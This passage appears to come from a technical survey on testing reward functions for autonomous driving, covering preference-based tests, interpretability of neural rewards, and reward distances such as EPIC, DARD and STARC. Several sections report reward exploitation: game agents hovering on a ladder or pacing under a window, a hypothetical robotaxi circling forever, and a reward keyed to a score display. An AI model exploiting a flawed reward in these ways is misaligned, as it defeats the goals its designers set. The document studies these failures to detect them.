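The guarantee therefore covers only the environment the engineer built the test for. Brown and colleagues prove that two questions can cover infinitely many environments, but the tester must be able to construct any test environment and read the robot's entire policy in each. The robot must also choose perfectly according to its reward function, which no trained driving policy does, and that function must use the same features as the human's. A neural network can supply the features, but nothing guarantees that they match what people care about.

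The strongest assumption is that the human knows their own reward function. Brown and colleagues dropped this assumption in a simulated driving task, where they built the test from answers to questions about pairs of drives. With a simulated human, one six-question test classified every candidate reward function correctly. A pilot with real human answers was 72% accurate, which is too low for a safety test, although it was only a first attempt.

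Muslimani and colleagues argue that a test based on optimal policies is too narrow for systems that are still learning. Two reward functions can have the same optimal policy but rank imperfect policies differently, and a car that learns on the road will be following imperfect policies as it drives.

### Rankings of realistic drives

Song, Li and colleagues (2025) collected preferences for recorded traffic scenes in *DriveCritic*. They first scored trained human drivers with the extended NAVSIM metric, the written rule that some developers use as a reward. The drivers averaged only 0.90 out of 1 on the test scenes, and many of the points they lost were for lane keeping and progress. The metric fails a car on lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, even to leave room for a stopped vehicle.

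The researchers then assembled 5,730 pairs of paths, mostly four seconds long, from scenes where the metric often differs from people's judgments. Each pair contains the human driver's path and an alternative from a fixed library. Their evaluator, a vision-language model, matched the human label on 76% of the test pairs. Without ties, that corresponds to a coefficient of 0.52.

The 76% is less impressive than it looks. The annotator preferred the human driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs, so always choosing that path would have been right 78% of the time. The evaluator received the paths in random order, so it could not simply apply that rule. The test is also limited because the lead author labelled all of it and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous. For training, the researchers assumed that the human path was better in pairs about lane keeping and had GPT-5, which was 82% accurate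 on the test set, label the rest.

A learned reward could do well on these pairs and still rank crashes too high. The researchers chose paths with full marks on everything except lane keeping and progress, so none of the pairs includes a collision that the car caused. An engineer could use them to test whether a reward function scores sensible detours correctly, but would need other drives to test it on dangerous driving.

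### A filter for racing rewards

Training a policy on every candidate reward function takes a long time, so it helps to discard the bad ones first with a quick check. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used the coefficient as this check. In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and the check kept the five that agreed best with earlier preferences. The researchers trained a policy on each of the five. A vision-language model then compared every pair of policies, which added ten preferences to the dataset.

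After four rounds, three of ten runs had produced a racing agent that finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a superhuman agent whose reward function experts had refined over a long period. The filter probably contributed little to these results. In a later analysis of all 400 preferences from the ten runs, the coefficient needed about 100 preferences to predict the vision-language model's choices between policies comfortably better than chance. Each run had collected only 30 by the time it filtered its last round.

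Ma and colleagues also used the average reward per step instead of the return, because their clips varied in length. This suits a long race, but in a driving test it would hide the effect of the constant −0.25. The crash has the highest return of the three drives, but it would have the lowest average, at −0.42 per step.

### Whose rankings count?

A high score shows that the reward agrees with particular people who followed particular instructions. Muslimani and colleagues had drives in Gran Turismo 7 ranked from most aggressive to most timid. When they treated aggressive driving as better, the learned penalty for collisions fell almost to zero, and the Soft-TAC policies collided significantly more often than policies trained on the default reward. The person who judged the Lunar Lander clips preferred a quick crash to hovering before an inevitable one because it saved fuel, which is a reasonable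 preference for a simulated spacecraft but not for a car.

Experts also disagree with one another. Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew Gran Turismo to compare pairs of policies. They agreed with each other 78.5% of the time, and the vision-language model agreed with them 74.1% of the time. At 78.5% agreement with no ties, one expert's answers would score about 0.57 against another's (0.785 − 0.215). A reward function that scores far higher against a single rater may be matching that rater's habits.

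Asking more people helps, but their combined answers may not form a ranking. For example, people might compare three hypothetical trips: a fast one that passes close to a cyclist, a slow one that waits behind the cyclist, and one that the operator cancels.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Fast | Slow | Cancelled |
| Cyclist | Slow | Cancelled | Fast |
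| Manager short of cars | Cancelled | Fast | Slow |

Two of the three people prefer fast to slow, two prefer slow to cancelled, and two prefer cancelled to fast. Any reward function that ranks the trips without ties must disagree with at least one of these majorities, so its score cannot exceed 0.33. Averaging doesn't settle whose interests should come first. Separate scores for passengers, cyclists and other groups would at least show who loses out under a reward function.

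Raters also make mistakes. If they answer 10% of 100 comparisons wrongly at random, a perfect reward function would score 0.8 on average, and chance would typically move the result by about 0.06 in either direction. A reward function that misorders only the dangerous pair would average 0.78, so the test could not distinguish the two. If five people judged that pair independently, with the same error rate, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. A majority vote doesn't remove mistakes that all the raters share, for instance because the video never shows the cyclist beside the car.

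### Why the test needs new drives

A reward function usually agrees with the comparisons used to fit it, whether or not it is right. With eight weights, as in Lunar Lander, engineers can match any answers to eight comparisons, even random ones, if the differences in features are linearly independent. With 16 such comparisons, they can still match half of all possible sets of answers. A neural network has far more freedom. A high score on the original comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the reward function is right, especially for a method such as Soft-TAC that trains the reward function on the score itself.

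Holding out some of the pairs is not enough if the same drives appear in the pairs used for fitting. A reward function that has learned to put A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so the third comparison tests nothing. This is a concern when comparisons come from rankings. For example, the lap-time data for Gran Turismo 7 contain 1,429 of the 1,540 possible comparisons between 56 drives. It is better to hold out whole drives, preferably including some from roads and weather that are not in the fitting data.

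Repeated use also weakens a test. The Lunar Lander participants who adjusted their weights while watching the coefficient were fitting the reward function to the expert's answers by hand. An automatic judge has the same limitation. Yang and colleagues note that DriveCritic could serve as a reward model or choose between candidate paths while the car is driving. A developer who used it for either purpose would need a different judge for the final test.

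That test also needs to be large. If a reward function correctly orders 100 out of 100 new, independent pairs, engineers can be 95% confident only that it misorders fewer than about 3% of similar pairs.

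## What is the reward responding to?

A reward function can rank every test drive correctly for the wrong reason, and the mistake may appear only when road conditions change. Engineers can look for such mistakes by finding out which features of a drive affect the reward. They can read the terms of a written formula, but with a neural network they have to vary the inputs and see how the output changes.

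### Reading the terms of a formula

Knox and colleagues begin their sanity checks with reward shaping. They follow the advice of two standard textbooks to reward outcomes and let the learning algorithm work out how to achieve them. An engineer looks for terms that instead reward a way of driving, then asks whether the designer used a safe method, such as potential-based shaping, or argued persuasively that the terms do no harm.

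Of the 19 papers in the survey, 13 clearly used shaping and another 2 arguably did. Their rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, keep away from other vehicles or steer straight at all times. One reward penalised changing lanes, which discourages dangerous weaving through traffic but also discourages a car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

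The three-drive example, with returns of 10 for success and −50 for a crash, shows how this can happen. Suppose staying in the lane beside the pedestrian leads to a crash 1% of the time, and changing lanes removes the risk. Staying has an expected return of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−50) = 9.4, while changing lanes has a return of 10. A penalty of 1 per lane change lowers the 10 to 9, so the car stays in its lane. With a crash return of −5,000, the car would change lanes in this case, but it would still stay whenever the risk was below about 0.02%. The lane-change penalty came from a task in which cars apparently could not collide, so it would become dangerous if someone reused it in real traffic.

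Terms that measure real outcomes can also conflict with safety. A fuel term discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues reply that a correctly weighted fuel term is far too small to outweigh a collision, so the best drive overall still scores highest. A shaping term gives no such assurance, because it rewards behaviour that has no value in itself.

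Shaping often speeds up training, so a designer may see quick progress and not notice that the best policy under the reward has become worse. Readers of published results can miss this too. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 shaped rewards in detail. None of the eight papers separated the shaping from the rest of the reward, and only two acknowledged using it. Just three reported the return of their trained policies. In the others, readers could not easily tell whether collisions came from a bad reward or from an algorithm that failed to maximise it.

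Designers can check for missing attributes by listing the outcomes that matter and looking for any that don't affect the reward. If a self-driving car's reward counts progress but ignores the passengers' experience, a smooth trip and a violent one get the same score, so the trained car may accelerate and brake hard. When designers can't list every outcome, they could penalise any large effect on the surroundings, but Knox and colleagues warn that this may have the same problems as shaping.

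To check for redundant attributes, the designer looks for an outcome that two terms measure. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, a dented bumper counts twice. The designer can't simply delete either term, because the collision term also covers injuries and the repair term also covers ordinary wear. One solution is to split the collision term into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and repairs, then drop the repairs part because the repair term already counts it.

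A reward formula also means little without a full description of the task. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail gave the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Such details can change what the reward favours. For a waiting car, a penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to 3 per minute at five steps a second, but 6 at ten. Knox and colleagues suspect that papers with missing details also tend to have worse rewards, though they did not test this.

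Engineers can apply the same checks to a learned reward if it is a weighted sum of named features. If it is a neural network, they can at least check the list of inputs. A network can't respond to an outcome if its inputs contain no information about it. The feeding robot's reward, for example, had no information about the food.

### How human answers can reward the means

Learning a reward from people can produce the same fault as shaping, because people's choices depend partly on what they expect to happen next. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly assumes she enjoys them will cook vegetables more often, when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

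Health is a terminal goal here, something Alice wants for its own sake, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, a means to it. The value V of a state is the reward a person can expect from that state onwards under the best policy, measured relative to the average. A state can therefore have a high value and a low reward. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it is a mixture of the true reward r and the value:

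r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

The share β is greater than 0 and at most 1. The paper uses an abstract example with three states to show how much damage a small share can do. A robotaxi can illustrate it. The taxi waits for a booking, which arrives at each step with a small probability ε. Carrying the passenger takes one step and costs 1. Dropping the passenger off earns M, and the taxi then goes back to waiting. Instead of dropping the passenger off, the taxi can also keep driving them around indefinitely.

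If the taxi completes its trips, its average reward per step is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, this is about 0.97. If it drives the passenger around forever, the average is −1, the worst possible. The table shows the effect of mixing in 5% of the value:

| State | True reward | Value compared with waiting | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passenger on board | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
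| Drop-off | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

Under the mixed reward, driving around earns 3.9 per step, while completing trips earns about 1.02 because the taxi spends most of its time waiting. With these numbers, a share of just over 2% is enough to make endless driving optimal. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any share, however small, endless driving is optimal once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

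They also show how ordinary comparisons can produce such a reward. In their model, a person judges a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state it ends in. The usual learning method assumes that people count only the rewards in the clip. Given unlimited comparisons between single steps that start in the same state, the method learns the value function plus a constant, provided the comparisons link all the states together. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

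Potential-based shaping also adds information about value when the designer uses the value function V as the potential, but it doesn't cause this harm. It adds reward when value rises and subtracts it when value falls, so a taxi gains nothing extra by keeping its passenger on board. A reward function that conflates reward with value rewards the taxi again at every step the passenger stays on board.

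Agents have made this mistake in games. Marklund and colleagues point to 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent was trained to play Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the reward was high there. In Private Eye, another agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window without catching him.

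The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that real rewards are unlikely to fit their exact definition. They expect the problem to arise when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and an agent can remain in a state with high value but low reward. Driving could meet both conditions, since a car arrives only once per trip but can spend a long time near its destination. An engineer could test for this by comparing the returns of a car that circles its destination and one that arrives.

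### Three ways to examine a neural reward

A neural network has no list of terms that an engineer can check for these faults. Michaud and colleagues used three methods for interpreting neural networks to study reward functions, and to their knowledge were the first to apply such methods to rewards. They expected rewards to be easier to understand than policies, because a goal is often simpler than the steps that achieve it. For example, a passenger on the way to an airport may know the destination without being able to predict the driver's next turn.

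Gradient saliency measures how much the reward would change if one input changed very slightly. The engineer feeds a single step of a drive to the network and calculates the reward's derivative with respect to each input. Plotting the sizes of these derivatives over the image shows which pixels the reward is most sensitive to. But the map only describes tiny changes. If a reward drops by 50 when the gap to a cyclist falls below one metre and is otherwise flat, the derivative is zero at both three metres and half a metre, so the cyclist would not show up on the map at either distance.

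Occlusion maps use larger changes. The engineer blurs a small patch of the image, reruns the network and records how much the reward changes, then repeats this across the whole image. Blurring hides an object's exact position and, if the input contains several frames, its motion. The method suits camera images, where an object covers many neighbouring pixels and no single pixel matters much.

Counterfactual inputs are scenes the engineer edits to test a specific idea. For the reward that values braking while a dashboard indicator is on, the engineer could erase the indicator and leave the braking unchanged. Edited scenes take longer to make than maps, so Michaud and colleagues recommend using maps to form a hypothesis and edited scenes to test it.

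### What the methods found in simple games

Michaud and colleagues trained their reward networks on the true rewards from an expert's play. The networks still learned some strange rules, even though true rewards should be easier to learn from than inconsistent human answers.

One of these was the grid-world rule, described earlier, of giving about 1 whenever no goal block was visible. The network received an image from before each move and another from after it. The task's own code finds the goal in the earlier image and checks whether the agent covers that spot in the later one. The saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the later image. This led the researchers to guess the rule, and they tested it with three edited scenes:

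| Edited scene | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goal blocks, with the agent reaching one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | Negative |

The scene with many blocks also showed that the network was subtracting reward for visible goals, which the original world could not have revealed.

They then trained rewards on two Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the occlusion map showed that the reward depended mostly on the position of the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the reward depended mostly on the score display. The Seaquest display changes at the same moment as the reward, so the network could predict the reward just by detecting a change in those pixels. In Breakout the display changes one step later, so it can't help predict the reward.

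Removing the display confirmed this. The Breakout reward stayed the same, while the Seaquest reward became much noisier.

### Why a strange response may be harmless

A reward that depends on something unexpected does not always lead to bad behaviour. The faulty grid-world reward still trained good policies after the researchers added a second goal. It gave slightly less than 0 everywhere except at a goal, so reaching a goal was still the best option.

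The Atari results were weaker. The table shows the average true return of policies trained for 10 million steps. The learned rewards came from images that included the score display:

| Game | Score display during policy training | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
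| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

Michaud and colleagues describe the Seaquest results without the display as somewhat comparable, although the learned reward produced only 58% of the return that the true reward did. The Breakout policies did even worse relative to the true reward, which a reader would not have predicted from the maps, because the Breakout reward depended on the ball, as it should.

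All three methods measure how much the reward changes, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Rescaling the reward does not change the optimal policy, but a small change can if it swaps the best option with the second-best. Michaud and colleagues therefore call their methods conservative, because they highlight many differences that do not matter. They also warn that the methods may miss real problems and create a false sense of security.

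The same fault can be harmless in one environment and disastrous in another. Michaud and colleagues imagine adding to the grid world an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. The faulty reward would encourage the agent to touch the object, after which the agent would earn nothing under the true reward. An engineer who finds a strange response in a learned reward should therefore look for situations where that response would change which action the reward favors.

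### What has improved since 2020

Most recent work on interpreting reward models concerns models that score chatbot text. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the reward model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers can often name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. *SAFER* (2025) uses this method to find features related to safety inside an existing reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the method into the reward model, so people can trace each score to a few features.

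Naming the features in a neural reward helps engineers read it more like a formula, but a named feature may not cause the score. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) identified one feature that responds to mathematical symbols and another that seems to respond to words about procedures. The second also responded to common function words, and the researchers do not claim that either feature causes the model's reasoning.

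Editing the inputs gives better evidence of cause. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why one answer scored higher than another. It tested each reason by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Even the best version passed both tests for fewer than half of its reasons (41% to 48%, depending on the reward model), though this was clearly better than GPT-4o (35% to 38%) and an older method (19% to 23%).

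Some failures may come from the editing, because it is hard to change only one thing. In an example from *RATE* (2024), a language model rewrote a mildly positive film review as negative, then as positive again. The final version was far more flattering than the original, and a "jumble of subplots" had become a "rich tapestry". Comparing the text edited once with the text edited twice, instead of with the original, helps cancel such side effects.

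A reward model can also pass a controlled test for a bias and still give biased answers higher scores in use. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested for a bias towards the word "AI", using pairs of answers with and without it. One reward model scored the version with the word higher 76.9% of the time, while four others showed no such preference. But when the paper used those four to pick the best of several answers from a biased chatbot, the biased answers still had higher average scores. They may have differed from the other answers in more than the tested word. An engineer should therefore also compare scores on the behaviour that a policy produces.

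Researchers can sometimes reduce a bias once they find it. For example, He and colleagues used the reasons they found to create new training pairs, which made the reward models harder to exploit. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined five reward models, most of them among the best available, and reduced the simpler biases by removing the internal signals associated with them.

The closest recent work on driving, *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026), looks at policies. It compares three driving agents with the same architecture and training data but different rewards, and measures attention, the weight each agent's network gives to different parts of the scene. An agent rewarded for following its route gave 33.5% of its attention to the route and 4.2% to other road users. An agent whose reward also included terms for comfort, speed and the time to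 a possible collision gave 16.4% to the route and 5.6% to other road users. The reward therefore affects what a policy attends to, but the paper does not claim that attention explains the policy's decisions. The three terms were also added at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the collision term.

### Removing a pedestrian from the scene

To test a camera-based driving reward, an engineer could remove a pedestrian from a recorded drive and keep everything else the same. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) shows that such edits are now practical. The paper tests driving models instead of rewards, but the editing would work the same way.

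The researchers outlined an object in each scene and tracked it through every frame and camera view in which it appeared. They corrected the outlines by hand, then used an image generator to replace the object with background. To choose the generator, they asked five people to rate edited clips from three candidates. The best one scored 4.61 out of 5, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, largely because it also removed shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers discarded scenes where traces remained, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights, because a reward network might respond to the glow as if the car were still there.

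The engineer also needs to know what the correct response would be. A single score with and without the pedestrian is hard to interpret, so it is better to compare two versions of the drive, one in which the car brakes and one in which it keeps its speed. These returns are invented to illustrate the test:

| Reward | Scene | Car brakes | Car keeps its speed | Advantage of braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
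| A | Pedestrian crossing | 8 | −50 | 58 |
| A | Pedestrian removed | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| B | Pedestrian crossing | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| B | Pedestrian removed | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Both rewards favour braking for the pedestrian, so comparing the original drives would not distinguish them. Removing the pedestrian shows that Reward B favours braking even when no one is crossing.

The advantage of braking is also unaffected by some harmless responses. Suppose Reward A gave 5 less to both drives whenever a pedestrian was visible. An occlusion map would highlight the pedestrian, but the advantage would stay at 58. Potential-based shaping also cancels if the potential is zero at every ending, because both drives start in the same state. The penalty could still matter if the car could choose a route with fewer pedestrians, so the engineer should also compare routes.

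Some edits should not affect the advantage of braking. If changing the colour of the pedestrian's coat does affect it, the reward is probably using something irrelevant. If removing a litter bin from the pavement affects it as much as removing the pedestrian does, the network may be responding to marks left by the editing. Manalu and colleagues used a similar control when they edited a driving model's written reasoning, comparing each change of meaning with a paraphrase that preserved it.

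Holding everything else fixed can also make a scene implausible. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) describes an elderly pedestrian who causes another pedestrian to change course, which makes the car slow down. If an engineer erases only the elderly pedestrian, the other one will appear to walk around empty space. Engineers can instead rerun the simulation without the elderly pedestrian, which tests the combined effect of everything that changes. They should also try removing several people at once, because in the paper's simulations, removing one person often had little effect on the car, but removing more than two such people together often changed its behaviour.

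Asking a vision-language reward model to explain its score can't replace these tests. When Manalu and colleagues removed an object from a scene, it disappeared from the driving models' explanations, but their planned paths did not always match the new explanations. Even in unedited scenes, one model's path followed its stated direction in only 71 of 155 cases.

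## How does the reward compare with other rewards?

Editing a scene tests how a reward function responds to one thing at a time. An engineer can also compare the whole function with another, such as an older reward that has worked well or a second reward fitted to the same drivers. Comparing their raw values is unreliable, because two reward functions can differ at every step and still make the same policies optimal. Researchers have designed distances between reward functions that ignore such differences.

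### How EPIC compares two rewards

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. They believed it was the first method to evaluate reward functions numerically without training a policy. It starts by removing potential-based shaping. For each transition, meaning a state s, an action a and the next state s′, it replaces the reward with

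C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The engineer draws the states S and S′ and the action A independently at random, and E is the average over those draws. If shaping lowers the reward for every step that starts in s, it also lowers the average of R(s, A, S′), which the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. The term with s′ likewise cancels the change that depends on the state where the step ends.

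EPIC then takes a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards. The distance is

D = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

As a small example, suppose a shuttle is always at a depot or a hospital, and at each step it either stays or makes the trip. The discount factor is 0.9, and the sample contains all four transitions equally often. These rewards are invented:

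| Transition | Reward A | Reward B | A and B, adjusted | Reward C | C, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at depot | 0 | 0 | −2.75 | 10 | 7.25 |
| Depot to hospital | 10 | −8 | 2.75 | 0 | −7.25 |
| Hospital to depot | 0 | 20 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Stay at hospital | 0 | 2 | −2.25 | 0 | −2.25 |

Under Reward A, the reward averages 5 for steps that start at the depot, 0 for steps that start at the hospital, and 2.5 overall. The reward for the trip to the hospital therefore becomes 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 − 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.75.

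Reward B is Reward A with shaping added, using a potential of −20 at the hospital. B penalises the trip that A rewards, and their raw values have a correlation of −0.65. After the adjustment the two are identical, so their distance is 0, and under both the shuttle does best by continually going back and forth. Reward C rewards the shuttle for staying at the depot. Its adjusted values have a correlation of −0.55 with A's, which gives a distance of 0.88.

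### Why ignoring a constant can be a mistake

Adding 5 to every number in the column for Reward A doesn't change the adjusted rewards, because the formula adds 5 and 0.9 × 5 and then subtracts the same amounts. This is correct for a task that never ends, where a constant c per step adds the same amount, c / (1 − γ), to every policy's return. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a constant of −0.25 lowers every return by 25. Gleave and colleagues assume endless, discounted tasks.

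Drives end, however, and in the three-drive example a constant of −0.25 gave the crash the highest return because the crash stopped the losses 300 steps early. The EPIC distance between the rewards with and without that constant is exactly 0. That would be right only if the wrecked car entered a final state with a reward of −0.25 at every step forever, because then crashing early would not avoid any losses. If the final state has no reward, the engineer should include it in the sample with a reward of 0 under both functions. The constant would then not apply to every transition, and the distance could rise above 0.

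The simpler method of correlating the returns of whole drives detects the constant easily. The returns of the three drives before and after the change have a correlation of −0.84, which gives a distance of 0.96. But if drives start in different places, shaping shifts their returns by different amounts, so this method can give equivalent rewards almost any distance. Gleave and colleagues found that it gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards in a task where an agent moved along a line towards its centre, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. The simpler method is safe if the drives share a starting state and any potential is zero at every ending.

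### How the choice of transitions affects EPIC

Each transition affects the correlation in proportion to how often it appears in the sample, so rare events hardly change it. Suppose two reward functions agree on ordinary driving, where half the adjusted rewards are 1 and half are −1. One transition in a million is a crash, which has an adjusted reward of −50 under one function and 50 under the other. The distance between the functions is only about 0.05, even though the second rewards the car for crashing.

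Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to exploit this weakness. In their Point Maze task, an agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the benchmark reward everywhere except near a distant spot on the other side of the wall, where it pays more than the real goal does. They compared Mirage and several learned rewards with the benchmark, using transitions from random actions, from an expert policy and from a mixture of the two. They also trained policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved:

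| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Fitted to demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

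With expert transitions, Mirage looks as good as the benchmark, although the policies trained on it were the worst in the table. Both the expert and the random actions rarely reached the false goal. Mixing the two exposed the problem because the expert often got round the wall and the random actions then led the agent away from the real goal. Recordings of good drivers would have the same weakness as the expert transitions, so engineers checking a driving reward would need to add mistakes, near misses and crashes, probably from a simulator.

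For the learned rewards, EPIC predicted which policies would do well, even in the changed maze. It can also distinguish two rewards that currently lead to the same behaviour. In a small grid world, two rewards had the same best route when every move worked as intended, but their EPIC distance was 0.27. They would favour different routes if the agent might slip, because one of them penalised falling off a cliff heavily enough to justify a detour.

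### Impossible transitions

EPIC draws the states in its averages independently, so it pairs states that could never follow each other. For example, a car might be on a motorway and, a tenth of a second later, in a car park in another city. A hand-written formula can still give a sensible number for such a jump, but a neural network wasn't trained on anything like it, so its output may be close to arbitrary. Those outputs enter every adjusted reward.

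Wulfe and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a reward that was correct for every possible transition and random for every impossible one. Policies trained on it did as well as policies trained on the benchmark, but its EPIC distance from the benchmark was 0.53 in the robot-arm task Reacher and 0.64 in a task where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls.

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The adjustment becomes

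C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state the car could reach from s in one step, and S″ is a state it could reach from s′ in one step. DARD then uses the same correlation and distance as EPIC. The transition in the last term may still be impossible, because S″ follows from s′ and not from S′. But both states are close to where the car was, so the jump is much smaller than a jump between two cities.

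The Reacher results show why the change matters. Wulfe and colleagues fitted one reward to numerical labels and another to comparisons, both generated from known rewards. They used transitions from uniformly random actions to measure the distance from the benchmark, then trained a policy on each reward:

| Reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Average return of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
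| Fitted to labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |
| Fitted to labels on shuffled transitions | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |

EPIC placed the reward fitted to comparisons closer to the benchmark than the other reward, although policies trained on it earned less than half as much. DARD ranked the two correctly. The EPIC distances have standard errors of 0.011 and 0.004 over five runs, so EPIC's wrong order may be due to chance. But EPIC still failed to show that one reward was far better than the other. The last row supports the explanation that impossible transitions caused this failure. When the researchers trained a reward on the kind of shuffled transitions that EPIC uses, that reward's distance from the benchmark fell to 0.027.

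The DARD distances are also hard to interpret by themselves. The distances of a reward that trained excellent policies and one that trained poor ones differ by only 0.014. An engineer could use DARD here to choose the better reward, but could not tell from a distance of 0.064 alone that the reward would train a poor policy.

### Where DARD is unreliable

DARD compares each reward with the rewards for nearby transitions. If these are all nearly equal, small errors in the learned reward can dominate the result. Wulfe and colleagues found this in Point Maze, where the reward changes little from one time step to the next. With random actions, the reward fitted to labels had a DARD distance of 0.195 and an EPIC distance of 0.015. When they made each time step five times as long, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. They had also lengthened the time steps in Reacher and added a reward for reaching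 the goal, so that nearby transitions would differ more. A driving reward that updates ten times a second may have the same problem, because ordinary driving changes little in a tenth of a second.

DARD also requires a good transition model. In these tasks, where a few positions and velocities describe the whole state, learned models worked nearly as well as the true simulator. But with expert transitions in Reacher, small prediction errors made the rewards look closer to the benchmark than they were. For a reward that takes camera images, the model would have to predict the next images for many possible actions. Wulfe and colleagues leave this to future work.

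The model must also stay accurate after deployment. An engineer who uses a model of dry roads learns little about how two rewards compare on ice, where the same steering leads to different states. EPIC avoids this assumption by including transitions that are impossible in training, but including them also makes it unreliable for neural networks.

### What STARC proves

A distance is more useful if it limits how much harm a wrong reward can do. Gleave and colleagues proved such a limit for EPIC. Suppose an engineer trains an optimal policy on reward R₂ when the right one was R₁. Then the loss in expected return under R₁ is at most

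16K × ‖R₁‖ × D / (1 − γ)

The norm ‖R₁‖ measures the typical size of the rewards. K must be large enough that, at every time step, no transition is more than K times as common under either optimal policy as it is in the sample. If the sample leaves out a transition that either policy makes, no finite K exists and the theorem does not apply.

The limit is also very loose. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so the loss can't exceed 200. With a distance of 0.165 and K at its minimum of 1, the formula gives a limit of 264, which doesn't rule out any possible loss.

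*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) argues that the formula also measures the loss against the wrong quantity, and that it should use the gap between the returns of the best and worst policies. If those returns are 10.0 and 9.9, a loss of 0.09 is 90% of the gap, however large the individual rewards are. The paper proves that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to this gap.

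For example, suppose two driving rewards both give 100 if the next step is sunny and −100 if it is rainy, each with a 50% chance whatever the car does. The first also gives 1 for a careful action and −1 for a dangerous one, and the second does the reverse. If careful and dangerous actions are equally common in the sample, the EPIC distance between the rewards is about 0.01, because the large weather term is the same in both. But the weather term adds the same expected reward to every policy, so the two rewards rank the policies in exactly opposite orders.

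Skalse and colleagues also prove that two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance even if they rank all policies identically in every environment. DARD has a similar fault, because rewards for impossible transitions can still affect its last term. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a limit on the loss for DARD.

Their replacement is a family of distances called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison. These distances remove shaping, but they also remove differences that disappear when the reward is averaged over the possible next states. One way to do both is to choose any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random, and calculate

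c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

V(s) is the expected return of π from state s, and S′ is a next state that can follow from taking action a in state s. In the weather example, the average over S′ removes the 100 and −100 and leaves two rewards that are exact opposites. STARC then divides each adjusted reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

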